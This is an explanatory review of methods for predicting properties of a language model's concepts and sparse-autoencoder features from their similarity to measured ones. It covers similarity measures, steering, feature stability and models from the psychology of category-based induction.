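# Predicting the properties of a neural network's concepts from their similarity to known ones

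## What is being predicted, and from what

People who learn that robins have sesamoid bones (small bones that sit inside tendons) are more likely to expect the same of sparrows than of whales. Psychologists call this category-based induction, which means extending a property from some categories to others. In *Inductive judgments about natural categories* (1975), Rips found that people generalize more readily from a typical species than from an atypical one. In *Category-based induction* (1990), Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues related the strength of such an inference to the similarity between the categories.

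The same reasoning may work on neural networks. A language model, a network trained to predict the next word of a text, represents robins, sparrows and whales as patterns of numbers, and researchers can compute how similar those patterns are. If concepts with similar patterns also have similar properties, researchers can measure the properties of a few concepts and use them to predict those of many others. That condition has to be tested, and it may hold for some kinds of property but not others.

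### The problem in general form

Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) show the problem as a table with ten species as rows, a new property as the column, and question marks in most cells. The task is to fill in those cells.

Stated generally, there is a set of concepts. A concept here is anything that a model represents as a unit, either a kind of thing with a name, such as robin, or a direction in the model's internal numbers that stands for a recurring pattern. For some of these, the known concepts, a researcher has measured the value of a property: y₁, y₂, and so on up to yₖ. The value may be a yes or no, a probability, or a quantity. There is also a similarity structure, a table that holds the similarity of every pair of concepts. The target concept t has a row in that table but no measured value, and the prediction for it is

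ŷₜ = g(sₜ₁, …, sₜₖ; y₁, …, yₖ),

where sₜ₁ is the similarity of the target to the first known concept and g is some rule for combining similarities and values.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a probability of 0.9 that robins have some property and 0.1 that whales do. Suppose also that sparrow has a similarity of 0.8 to robin and 0.2 to whale. The prediction for sparrows depends on the rule used, and averaging the two known probabilities, weighted by similarity, gives 0.74.

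The right similarity table depends on the property being predicted. Misra (2021), in *On Semantic Cognition, Inductive Generalization, and Language Models*, points out that people extend biological information between related animals (from robin to swan) but may extend information about behavior between animals that share a habit (from hawk to tiger). A table that puts hawks near robins and far from tigers would therefore be useful for predicting biological properties but misleading for behavioral ones.

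### Three kinds of property

Some properties are attributes that a model already associates with a concept, for example that penguins swim. (Psychologists usually call these features, but that word has a separate technical meaning in neural network research, explained below.) A researcher can measure an attribute by asking the model, or by comparing the probabilities it gives to "swim" and to other words after "penguins can". To predict the attribute, the researcher leaves penguins out and infers the answer from the other concepts in the table, such as robins, ducks and seals. Penguins are a fair test of a prediction rule because their nearest neighbors are probably other birds, most of which do not swim.

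Other properties are new facts that the model may or may not extend from one concept to another. Misra's example is "robins can queem". "Queem" is a made-up verb, so the model cannot have memorized anything about it. The test is whether the model then rates "canaries can queem" as more likely than "giraffes can queem". Psychologists give people the same task, as described in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023). The premises assign a property to one or more categories, and the person judges whether another category shares it.

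A language model can get a new fact from its prompt, the text it reads before it answers, or from its training text. Only the second changes the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024), studied facts given in the prompt and found a role for both similarity and taxonomy, a tree of categories in which members inherit the properties of the categories above them. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, in *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), instead trained models on sentences about invented entities with invented properties. The value to predict is the probability that such a model then assigns to a property for an entity that the training text never paired with it.

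The remaining kind of property is the effect of changing a concept's internal representation. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) gives an unusual example. One internal direction is active when the model reads names of months such as "January". Adding that direction to the model's internal state makes the model produce the digits of years. The property here is what the model does after the change, which nobody could have inferred from the label "months" alone.

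### Activations, features and interventions

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, each performing one round of computation. After each layer, the model holds a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. The open model Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team's release of tools for looking inside its models.

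The usual measure of likeness between two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. Dividing by the lengths makes the cosine depend only on direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, so their cosine is 1. The cosine is 0.96 for (3, 4) and (4, 3), 0 for the perpendicular vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3), and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

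Any one activation vector mixes many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to take the mixture apart. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation vector h into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from it:

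ĥ = b + Dz.

Here b is a constant vector, and D is a matrix whose columns, called decoder directions, make up the SAE's dictionary. Each entry of z is the strength of one direction in the sum. A feature is one unit of this dictionary. Training rewards a close reconstruction and a sparse z, but not agreement with human concepts, so any name given to a feature is a hypothesis. The name often comes from another language model, which reads the passages where the feature is most active and summarizes what they have in common.

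The SAEs for Qwen3-8B each have 65,536 features, sixteen times the 4,096 dimensions of the activation vector, and use only the 50 or 100 most active features for any token. At most 4,096 directions in that space can be at right angles to one another, so some of the features' directions must overlap. The cosine between two directions measures how much they overlap.

Researchers change a model's internal state in two main ways. Steering adds a concept's direction d to the activation,

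h′ = h + αd,

where α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the concept. In one case from *Qwen-Scope*, a model answered an English prompt with stretches of Chinese in the text. The researchers found a highly active feature for Chinese and suppressed it, and the answer came out in English.

Ablation removes the direction instead. For an SAE feature, this means setting its entry in z to zero. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) explains that this is the same as subtracting the feature's decoder direction, scaled by its current strength, from the activation. For a direction from another source, researchers subtract the part of the activation that lies along it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) did this at layer 20 of a model and counted the statements on which the model's behavior flipped. It also ablated random features as a control, since any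 damage might change an answer.

The SAE's reconstruction ĥ is never perfect, so in both operations, replacing the original activation with it also discards the part that the SAE missed. The measured effect then includes the effect of that loss as well as the effect of the edit. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change, D(z′ − z), to the original activation, which keeps the missed part.

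Steering and ablation can give different results for the same feature. Ablating a feature that is inactive on a given text has no effect, while steering can add the feature to that text. Ablating a feature that the model uses may also have little effect if the model can reach the same answer another way. The two effects are therefore separate properties, and a prediction must specify which one it is about.

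Knowing when a feature is active also isn't enough to predict its effect. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), score features separately for how well they match the text that activates them and how well they match what the model writes under steering. Features that score high only on the first measure steer poorly. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes the related point that changing a feature with a stronger statistical association with a behavior does not necessarily affect that behavior more.

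### Why predict instead of measuring

Predicting the properties of internal features is useful because measuring them directly takes a lot of computation. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a feature must be steered before a model refuses ten percentage points more of the requests it receives. For each feature, they generated answers to 100 prompts at each of eight steering strengths, or 800 answers, not counting the unsteered baseline. Testing every feature for this one behavior at a single layer would take about 13 million answers with their smallest dictionary (16,384 features) and about 105 million with their largest (131,072 features). They measured only between 75 and 300 features in each setting. The cosines between decoder directions can be computed from the SAE's weights without running the model.

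Dictionaries of this size are common. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses public SAEs with up to about 262,000 features. *Qwen-Scope* supplies a separate SAE for every layer, so Qwen3-8B alone has about 2.4 million features. Predictions can be useful here without replacing measurement. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) proposes using them as a screen to choose which features to put through the more resource-intensive test.

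A screen only needs the right order, and this is why much of the work reports a rank correlation. Spearman's version, written ρ, replaces the predicted values by their ranks, does the same to the measured values, and correlates the two sets of ranks. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of concepts and d is the difference between a concept's two ranks. A perfect match gives 1, a reversed order gives −1, and a prediction that gets five features right except for swapping two neighbors gives 0.9. The measure ignores size. Predictions of 1, 2 and 3 for features whose measured values are 10, 11 and 5,000 still earn a perfect score. The difference is a live one: Khan and colleagues could partly rank their features by the steering they needed but could hardly predict the amount.

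A developer who is about to add text to a model's training data would like to know beforehand which other entities will pick up the properties stated in it, and especially which will pick them up wrongly. Measuring directly how new facts spread comes too late for this, because it requires training the model on them. Sobotka and colleagues continued training for 10,000 steps, mixed their invented facts into the first half, and repeated the whole procedure with three different invented vocabularies.

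The case for prediction is weakest for attributes, because asking a model whether penguins swim takes little compute. A modern model could answer all 4,080 questions in the data that Osherson and colleagues used (48 animals and 85 attributes) in an afternoon, although the number of questions does grow quickly. Attributes are useful mainly for testing prediction methods, because a researcher can easily check every prediction against the model's answer.

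### What the model believes and what is true

A prediction can be right about penguins but wrong about what a model associates with them, or the reverse. For example, penguins swim, but a model might not associate swimming with penguins.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) deliberately made a language model's beliefs differ from the facts. They trained it on synthetic documents in which cakes bake at 450 °F instead of the usual 350 °F. Then they checked whether the false figure appeared in tasks that didn't ask about it directly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Suppose a researcher predicts, because muffins are similar to cakes, that this model will also recommend too hot an oven for muffins. That prediction may well be correct, whereas a prediction of 350 °F could be wrong about the model even though it is the right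 temperature for muffins.

The model's own answers are therefore the right standard for the prediction. Comparing the prediction with a biology textbook would test both the rule and the model's knowledge, so a failure could come from either. For invented verbs and the effects of steering, there are no facts about the outside world to compare with.

"Belief" is a loose word when applied to a model, and Slocum and colleagues measure it in three ways: whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its internal representation of the claim resembles that of true statements. These measures can give different results. One model, trained to hold that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used the law to solve physics problems but could identify the law as false when asked to criticize a text containing it. A prediction about whether such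 a model believes a claim is therefore ambiguous until we choose which measure to predict.

### The order of work

The first step is to choose a vector to represent each concept. Sobotka and colleagues, for instance, use the activation at the last token of an entity's name, from a layer somewhat past the middle of the model. For an SAE feature, the decoder direction can serve as the vector. The next step is to compare each pair of vectors, which produces the similarity table. A rule then combines the target's similarities with the values of the known concepts to predict the target's value.

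Last, the researcher runs a held-out test, measuring the predicted property directly in a sample of concepts that were not used to fit or choose the rule. Duan fitted a rule on some of the 300 features measured in each model, used it to rank features left out of the fitting, and then steered the top- and bottom-ranked features on new passages of text to see whether they differed.

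## How to represent concepts and measure their similarity

A similarity table depends on the vectors used to represent the concepts and the measure used to compare them. Changing either can change which known concepts are nearest to the target, and therefore the prediction.

### The vector

The easiest vector to get for a named concept is a word embedding, a fixed list of numbers that a model stores for each word in its vocabulary. Many language models have one set of embeddings for the words they read and another for the words they write. To predict the next word, the model takes the dot product of its final activation with each word's output vector, or unembedding, and turns the scores into probabilities. A researcher can copy either set from the weights without running the model.

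Embeddings contain a lot of information about taxonomy. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) studies word2vec, an older method that learns embeddings from how often words appear near one another. The directions along which those embeddings vary most separate the branches of WordNet, a large taxonomy of English words, from the broadest to the finest. The same pattern appears in language models. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models.

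However, a stored embedding gives each word only one vector. The animal and the wax stamp share the vector for "seal", which may put seals too far from walruses and too close to envelopes. Names that take several tokens are also a problem. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "Babe Ruth", which the method of Park et al. cannot handle because it only works for single tokens.

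Activations avoid both problems. After the words "the zoo bought a", the activation for "seal" can reflect the animal sense. The context has to come first because these models process text from left to right. For the same reason, only the last token of a long name can reflect the whole name, so it is the natural choice. The activation also contains information specific to the sentence (here, about zoos and buying), which averaging over many sentences reduces. This requires one short run of the model per sentence.

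The choice of layer matters too. In early layers, an activation is still close to the embedding of the current token, while the last layers mostly prepare the prediction of the next token. A layer near the middle is a reasonable place to start, but no layer is right for every property. A researcher can try several layers on the known concepts and keep the one that gives the best predictions, as long as the held-out concepts aren't used to choose it.

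An SAE feature has two vectors of its own. The encoder computes the strength of feature i as

zᵢ = σ(eᵢ · h + bᵢ),

where eᵢ is the feature's encoder direction, bᵢ is a constant, and σ sets most of the strengths to zero. The encoder direction therefore determines which activations turn the feature on. The decoder direction is the more natural choice for predicting the effects of steering, because it is the vector that steering adds.

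An SAE can lack features for concepts that the model knows. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an earlier finding that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. To address such gaps, O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs only on medical text. These SAEs explained up to 20% more of the variance in activations on medical text than general-purpose SAEs did. An SAE trained on a narrow subject may therefore supply neighbors for concepts in that subject that a general-purpose SAE lacks.

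It is also possible to take the vectors from people. Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding (SPoSE) starts from a task in which participants see three objects and pick the odd one out. A fitting procedure gives each object a vector x of non-negative numbers, most of them zero, so that the formula

P(k is the odd one out) = exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ)]

matches the participants' choices as closely as possible. Suppose robin and sparrow have a dot product of 2, and each has a dot product of 0.5 with whale. The formula then gives a 69% chance that people pick the whale. Collecting the judgments is expensive: just 48 animals form 17,296 different triples, although the fit needs only a sample of them. SPoSE captures what people find similar, so it can predict a model's behavior only to the extent that the model groups things as people do. It also has nothing to offer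 for SAE features, which people cannot look at and compare in this way. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra used it as one of their two similarity measures, next to embeddings with a separate vector for each sense of a word.

### The measure

Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors, and Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between their endpoints, does not. The difference disappears when all the vectors have length 1. As Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, shows, in that case

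|u − v|² = 2(1 − cos(u, v)),

so a higher cosine always goes with a smaller distance, and both measures give the same neighbor list. Researchers usually fix the length of SAE decoder directions at 1, so they can use either measure. Activations and word embeddings vary in length, and there the choice depends on whether the length carries information about the property. Both measures are cheap to compute.

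We can also compare SAE features by counting how often two of them are active on the same token. This measures association in text rather than similarity of meaning. Features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" may point in similar directions but almost never be active on the same token. Counting also requires a lot of text when features are rare. In the GPT-2 dictionaries studied in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026), the features that rarely reappeared when training was repeated were active on 0.18% of tokens on average. Two unrelated features that rare would both be active on about three tokens in a million.

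In TopK SAEs, which keep only the highest-scoring features for each token, the counts also depend on the cutoff. Li (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* that weakening a single feature by 10% changed which features passed the cutoff in the next layer in 19% to 25% of cases. A pair of features may therefore seem never to occur together only because one usually falls just below the cutoff. Correlating the encoder's scores before the cutoff is applied would avoid this.

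The most direct way to measure the similarity of two concepts is to steer with each one, record how the probabilities of the next word change, and compute the similarity between the two lists of changes. This is the right kind of similarity for predicting the effects of interventions, but measuring it requires running the interventions, which prediction is supposed to avoid. A version that needs less computation multiplies a feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, which gives a list of the words that the feature directly makes more or less likely. O'Neill and colleagues use this version when they write explanations of features. It leaves out the feature's effects through later layers.

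### Shared offsets and dominant dimensions

Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, and the origin may have no special meaning. Take three concepts with the vectors A = (10, 1), B = (10, −1) and C = (5, 1). By raw cosine, A is closest to C, with 0.995 against 0.980 for B. All three vectors have a large first entry, however, and this makes every pair look alike. The mean of the three is (8.33, 0.33), and subtracting it leaves

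A′ = (1.67, 0.67), B′ = (1.67, −1.33), C′ = (−3.33, 0.67).

Now A is closer to B than to C, with cosines of 0.49 and −0.84. If B and C are the known concepts and have different values for the property, this step can reverse the prediction for A. The step doesn't change Euclidean distances because it moves all the points together, so A is closer to B both before and after (2 from B and 5 from C).

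Centering can distort similarities when the set of concepts is small. With only two concepts, subtracting their mean always leaves two opposite vectors, with a cosine of −1, however similar the concepts are. Researchers should therefore compute the mean from a large and varied set of concepts, and keep it fixed when they add a new target to the table.

A few dimensions can also dominate the table after centering, because the vectors vary much more along them than along the others. One can rescale every dimension to the same variance or delete the directions of greatest variance. Deletion can be risky, because in word2vec those directions separated the broadest categories. Deleting them could remove the distinction between animals and tools, and leave neighbor lists that depend only on finer differences. This could hurt predictions of "breathes", which follows the broad division, but might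 help with "has stripes", which does not.

Word frequency distorts cosines less visibly. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) includes a regression on 2,710 cases in which a word, or a pair of words, had the same meaning in two contexts. Each doubling of the word's frequency went with a cosine about 0.01 lower, so the cosine between two uses with the same meaning would be about 0.1 lower for a word a thousand times as common as another. A word's number of senses made no significant difference once the regression accounted for frequency. Common words may therefore seem to have no close neighbors, and a fixed threshold such as "cosine above 0.8" would be stricter for them than for rare words.

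### Arbitrary scaling and the causal inner product

A deeper problem is that a model's predictions do not determine the cosines between its vectors. For example, two words with the output vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If the final activation is (2, 1), the words' scores, which are the dot products of their vectors with the activation, are 3 and 1. Multiplying the first entry of each word vector by 3 and dividing the first entry of the activation by 3 leaves the scores unchanged but raises the cosine to 0.8.

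*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) analyzes this freedom to rescale the dimensions in the simple linear models behind some recommendation systems, which score an item for a user by a dot product. With one common training objective, any such rescaling is an equally good solution. In an extreme case, one of these rescalings gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. In a simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, three reasonable rescalings produced tables of item similarities that looked very different. Another objective, which penalizes the size of the user vectors and the item vectors separately, fixes the scaling, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether it gives the best similarities.

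Bouhsine accepts the mathematics but argues that training causes the problem. If training keeps every vector at length 1, arbitrary rescaling is no longer possible and cosines are meaningful. Normalizing the vectors after training does not help, because the arbitrary scaling has already changed their directions. The two papers agree on this point, and the problem applies to most language models because they do not train their embeddings at a fixed length. The fixed length of SAE decoder directions does not solve it either, because those directions are in the model's activation space and share whatever scaling that space has.

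Steck and colleagues only prove their result for linear models and expect similar trouble in deep ones. For the output layer of a language model, a proof takes one line. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general form: replace each word's output vector γ by A(γ − γ₀), where A is any invertible matrix and γ₀ any constant vector, and replace the final activation λ by A⁻ᵀλ. Each score becomes

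(A⁻ᵀλ) · A(γ − γ₀) = λ · γ − λ · γ₀.

The last term is the same for every word, so it cancels when the model turns scores into probabilities. Shifts, rotations and stretches of the word vectors therefore leave the output unchanged, but most of them change the cosines. Choosing a similarity measure involves deciding which of these changes to ignore. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes a similar point about the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions, describing it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

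Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose to choose the measure by what it should say about meaning. They represent a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept. The direction for Spanish versus English, for example, is the average of differences such as "good" minus "bueno". Two concepts are causally separable if either can vary without the other, as a word's language can vary independently of whether it refers to a man or a woman. Park and colleagues call an inner product (a generalized dot product) causal if it is zero for every pair of causally separable concepts. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) gives the formula in common use:

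⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ M v, with M = Cov(W)⁻¹,

where W holds the output vectors of the whole vocabulary and Cov(W) is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction. The formula divides out that variation, so no dimension can dominate merely because it is large. Suppose the vocabulary has a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation. Then the directions (10, 1) and (10, −1), with their cosine of 0.980, have a causal inner product of 100/100 − 1 = 0. Applying any invertible matrix to the entire vocabulary changes u, v and M together and leaves the result the same, which solves the problem of arbitrary scaling.

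The formula needs only the weights and one matrix inversion, but it applies to output vectors, not directly to activations in the middle of the model. For directions added to the final activation, the matching formula is uᵀ Cov(W) v. Apart from a constant factor, this is the dot product of the two directions' effects on the scores of all words, after subtracting each effect's average over those words. So at the last layer, correcting for arbitrary scaling is equivalent to comparing direct effects.

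Park and colleagues report that the choice of inner product made a fundamental difference in their experiments on LLaMA-2. But near-zero similarities are weaker evidence than they seem. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a critique of this line of work, finds the same right angles almost everywhere, including between concepts where the theory does not predict them. Some of this follows from the number of dimensions alone, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. Any two directions are therefore likely to have a causal inner product near zero, and only clearly larger values identify neighbors.

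### How stable SAE features are

Another problem with SAE features is that training a second SAE on the same activations may not produce the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They then matched features one-to-one between the SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

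Only 42% of the features were shared. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight. In a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, 30% of the 131,000 features were shared. Longer training increased the overlap, and a larger dictionary reduced it.

A feature can have a convincing explanation and still not recur in another SAE. One feature of the Pythia SAE responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it was active. The feature it was matched with in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of only 0.10, responded to single characters inside longer words.

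The encoder and decoder pairings can also give a feature different partners. Paulo and Belrose found that when this happens, the cosines are usually low in both pairings. Even when both pairings give the same partner, the match can be poor. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, the reference SAE was trained on 500 million tokens. When it was compared with an SAE trained on 5 million, the two pairings gave the same partner for 66.6% of features, but only 2.2% had cosines above 0.7 in both. At 50 million tokens, the figures were 83.5% and 28.9%. In one pair that was the same in both pairings, with cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, one feature responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

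Every feature has a nearest neighbor, even if nothing in the dictionary resembles it, so a neighbor list should include the cosines. A prediction from neighbors with a cosine of 0.4 deserves much less trust than one from neighbors with a cosine of 0.9. Comparing the lists from encoder and decoder directions is an easy additional check because both sets of weights are already available, but it can only rule neighbors out.

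Gerasimov and colleagues report better results. They trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the runs, with 52% of features reappearing in at least 95% of the runs and 10% in at most 5%. The 75% is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the models, layers and dictionary sizes differ and Gerasimov and colleagues ignored the encoder. They also let several features share a partner, but one-to-one pairing gave almost the same matches.

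Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing random sets of unstable features from the reconstruction damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. This was true even though they removed four times as many unstable features, to make up for how rarely those are active. Many of the unstable features responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. More training reduced the share of unstable features, but about 8% of features were still unstable with 10 billion tokens.

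These features do not recur individually, but together they occupy much the same region in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of variation among one run's unstable features accounted for the unstable features of other runs almost as well as for its own. They suggest that this region can be divided into features in several equally good ways, and that the seed determines which one a run learns. To test this, they built an artificial dataset with 80 true features spread over 32 dimensions and 20 more confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 features almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce instability, but they acknowledge it does not show that the mechanism accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

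For unstable features, one option is to measure how much of a target's direction lies inside the region that a group of known features spans, but the group must be small enough to span only a few dimensions. In GPT-2, the known features span a region whose effective number of dimensions is about 60% of the total, so even a random direction would have about 77% of its length (the square root of 0.6) inside it.

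Li's results suggest that neighbors could also be transferred between SAEs by matching each feature to a combination of features. He trained SAEs on Pythia-70M from six seeds and reconstructed each one's decoder directions from another's. A single direction was enough for only 20% of them, and the rest needed a combination of several. He then used both kinds of match to translate a table of how strongly each feature affects those in the next layer. Combinations reproduced 57% of the table, by squared size, and one-to-one pairing reproduced 22%. So if a known feature has no single counterpart in a new SAE, its measured value may belong to a weighted group of features there, and assigning it to the nearest one could mislead.

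It is therefore risky to rely on a single SAE's neighbor lists, because training with another seed would have produced some different neighbors. Training a second SAE with a different seed and repeating the prediction would show how much the prediction depends on the seed. Where that takes too much compute, the features' written explanations can be used to roughly filter out unstable features. Given only these explanations, GPT-5 distinguished Gerasimov and colleagues' stable features from the unstable ones with 88% accuracy.

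## How to turn similarity into a prediction

Most of the rules for turning a similarity table into a prediction began in psychology as explanations of human judgment. Language models may or may not reason the same way, but the human findings are still useful because most of them show something that a plain average over similar cases would miss.

### What people do

Rips asked people to imagine a small island where every member of one species had a new contagious disease, and to estimate what proportion of another species would have it. *Properties of inductive reasoning* (Heit, 2000), a review of 25 years of such experiments, reports that people generalized more from rabbits to dogs than from rabbits to bears, because rabbits and dogs are more similar. They also generalized more from blue jays, which are typical birds, than from geese. Similarity and the typicality of the known species had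 separate effects. Rips found no effect of the typicality of the species being predicted, but later experiments that held similarity constant found a modest one.

What people know about diseases can influence their answers, so later experiments used blank properties, which most people know nothing about, such as "secretes uric acid crystals". These experiments also told people that more than one species had the property. Additional species usually make people more confident in the conclusion, which psychologists call monotonicity. Varied species increase confidence more than similar ones do, which psychologists call diversity. For example, people are more confident that hawks have a property if they are told that robins and penguins have it than if they are told that robins and sparrows have it.

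Monotonicity has exceptions. In *Extending the Domain of a Feature-based Model of Property Induction*, Sloman and Wisniewski (1992) report that introductory psychology students found the inference from flies to bees more convincing than the inference from flies and aardvarks to bees, so adding a fact about aardvarks weakened the argument.

People also often judge the inference from tigers to buffaloes to be stronger than the reverse, but the evidence for this asymmetry is weaker than for the other effects. When Osherson and colleagues asked people to choose between the inference from bats to mice and the reverse, the answers were evenly divided. They found a reliable asymmetry only after telling people that one inference is always at least slightly better than the other.

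We can compare the rules using the invented similarities below. Penguins are closer to whales than the other birds are because penguins and whales both swim in the sea.

| | robin | sparrow | penguin | whale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| sparrow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| penguin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| whale | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

### Nearest neighbor

The simplest rule copies the value of the most similar known concept:

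ŷₜ = yⱼ, where j is the known concept with the largest sₜⱼ.

Suppose robins have a property, coded as +1, and whales lack it, coded as −1. Robin is the nearest known concept to both sparrow and penguin, so the rule predicts +1 for both. The evidence is much better for sparrows, because sparrow's similarity is 0.9 to robin and 0.1 to whale, while penguin's is 0.5 and 0.4. If penguin's similarity to whale rose from 0.4 to 0.51, the prediction for penguins would reverse, and using a different layer could easily change a cosine similarity by that much.

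If robin is the only known concept, the rule predicts +1 for every target, including whale. The similarities can still rank the targets, with sparrow first and whale last.

Averaging over several neighbors makes the prediction less sensitive to any one similarity, but it can count almost the same evidence several times. This happens if, for example, the known concepts include robins, finches and wrens, which are nearly the same for this purpose.

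### Similarity and coverage

*Bayesian Models of Inductive Generalization* (Sanjana and Tenenbaum) gives an example in which similarity alone seems to fail. People judge horses to be more similar to gorillas than to chimps, and much more similar to either than to squirrels. By similarity alone, a disease that affects chimps and gorillas should be more likely to affect horses than one that affects chimps and squirrels. Yet the second disease seems more likely to affect horses, because chimps and squirrels represent a wider range of mammals.

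The similarity-coverage model of Osherson and colleagues adds a term for this. Let C be the smallest category that contains the known concepts and the target. The strength of the inference is

α · maxᵢ sₜᵢ + (1 − α) · (1/|C|) · Σ maxᵢ s꜀ᵢ,

where i runs over the known concepts, the sum runs over the members c of C, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The first part is the target's similarity to its nearest known concept. The second part, coverage, is the same quantity averaged over the whole category.

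Suppose we know only that robins have the property, and set α to 0.5. For sparrows and penguins, the smallest category is birds, and robins' coverage of the three birds in the table is (1 + 0.9 + 0.5)/3 = 0.8. The strength is 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85 for sparrows and 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.65 for penguins. For whales, the smallest category is all four animals, which lowers coverage to 2.5/4 = 0.625, and the strength is 0.05 + 0.31 = 0.36. These numbers measure the strength of an argument and should not be read as probabilities.

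The formula explains typicality because a typical bird is similar to many other birds and so covers the category better. If penguin is the known concept, coverage of birds is only 0.67. This difference in coverage also makes predictions asymmetric. The strength is 0.65 from robin to penguin but 0.58 from penguin to robin, even though the similarity is the same in both directions. The effect of diversity is clearest when the conclusion is about the whole category, because the strength then equals the coverage. Coverage of the four animals is 0.85 for robin and whale together, compared with 0.65 for robin and sparrow.

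The model can also explain why adding aardvarks to flies weakens the inference to bees. The smallest category that includes flies and bees is insects, which flies cover fairly well. Adding aardvarks widens the category to animals, which flies and aardvarks may cover poorly. Sloman found another exception that the model cannot explain. People judged the inference from crocodiles to alligators to be stronger than the one from crocodiles and kingsnakes. All three are reptiles, so adding kingsnakes does not widen the category and can only raise the strength that the model predicts.

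Sanjana and Tenenbaum tested the model on people's rankings of 36 inferences from two mammals to horses and 45 inferences from three mammals to all mammals, both collected by Osherson and colleagues. The model did well on both sets. A version that added up the similarities instead of taking the largest did far worse, and its predictions for the inferences to all mammals were negatively correlated with people's rankings. Adding up similarities gives extra weight to known concepts that are near duplicates of one another.

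The model has two limitations when applied to neural networks. It only uses known concepts that have the property, so it cannot use the fact about whales in the earlier example. It also needs a ready-made set of categories. WordNet provides one for animals, but a researcher working with SAE features would have to create categories by clustering the features' decoder directions. The coverage term would then depend on the clustering.

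### Shared attributes

Sloman's feature-based model, which he proposed in 1991 and presented at length in 1993, represents each concept as a list of attributes and needs no categories. An inference is stronger the more of the target's attributes the known concepts share. The model computes this strength with a very small neural network that has one input for each attribute and one output for the new property.

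The weights w between inputs and output start at zero. For each known concept P, the network changes the weight of attribute i by

Δwᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)(1 − a(P)) Fᵢ(P),

where a(P) is the network's output for P before the change. The prediction for a target t is

a(t) = w · F(t) / |F(t)|².

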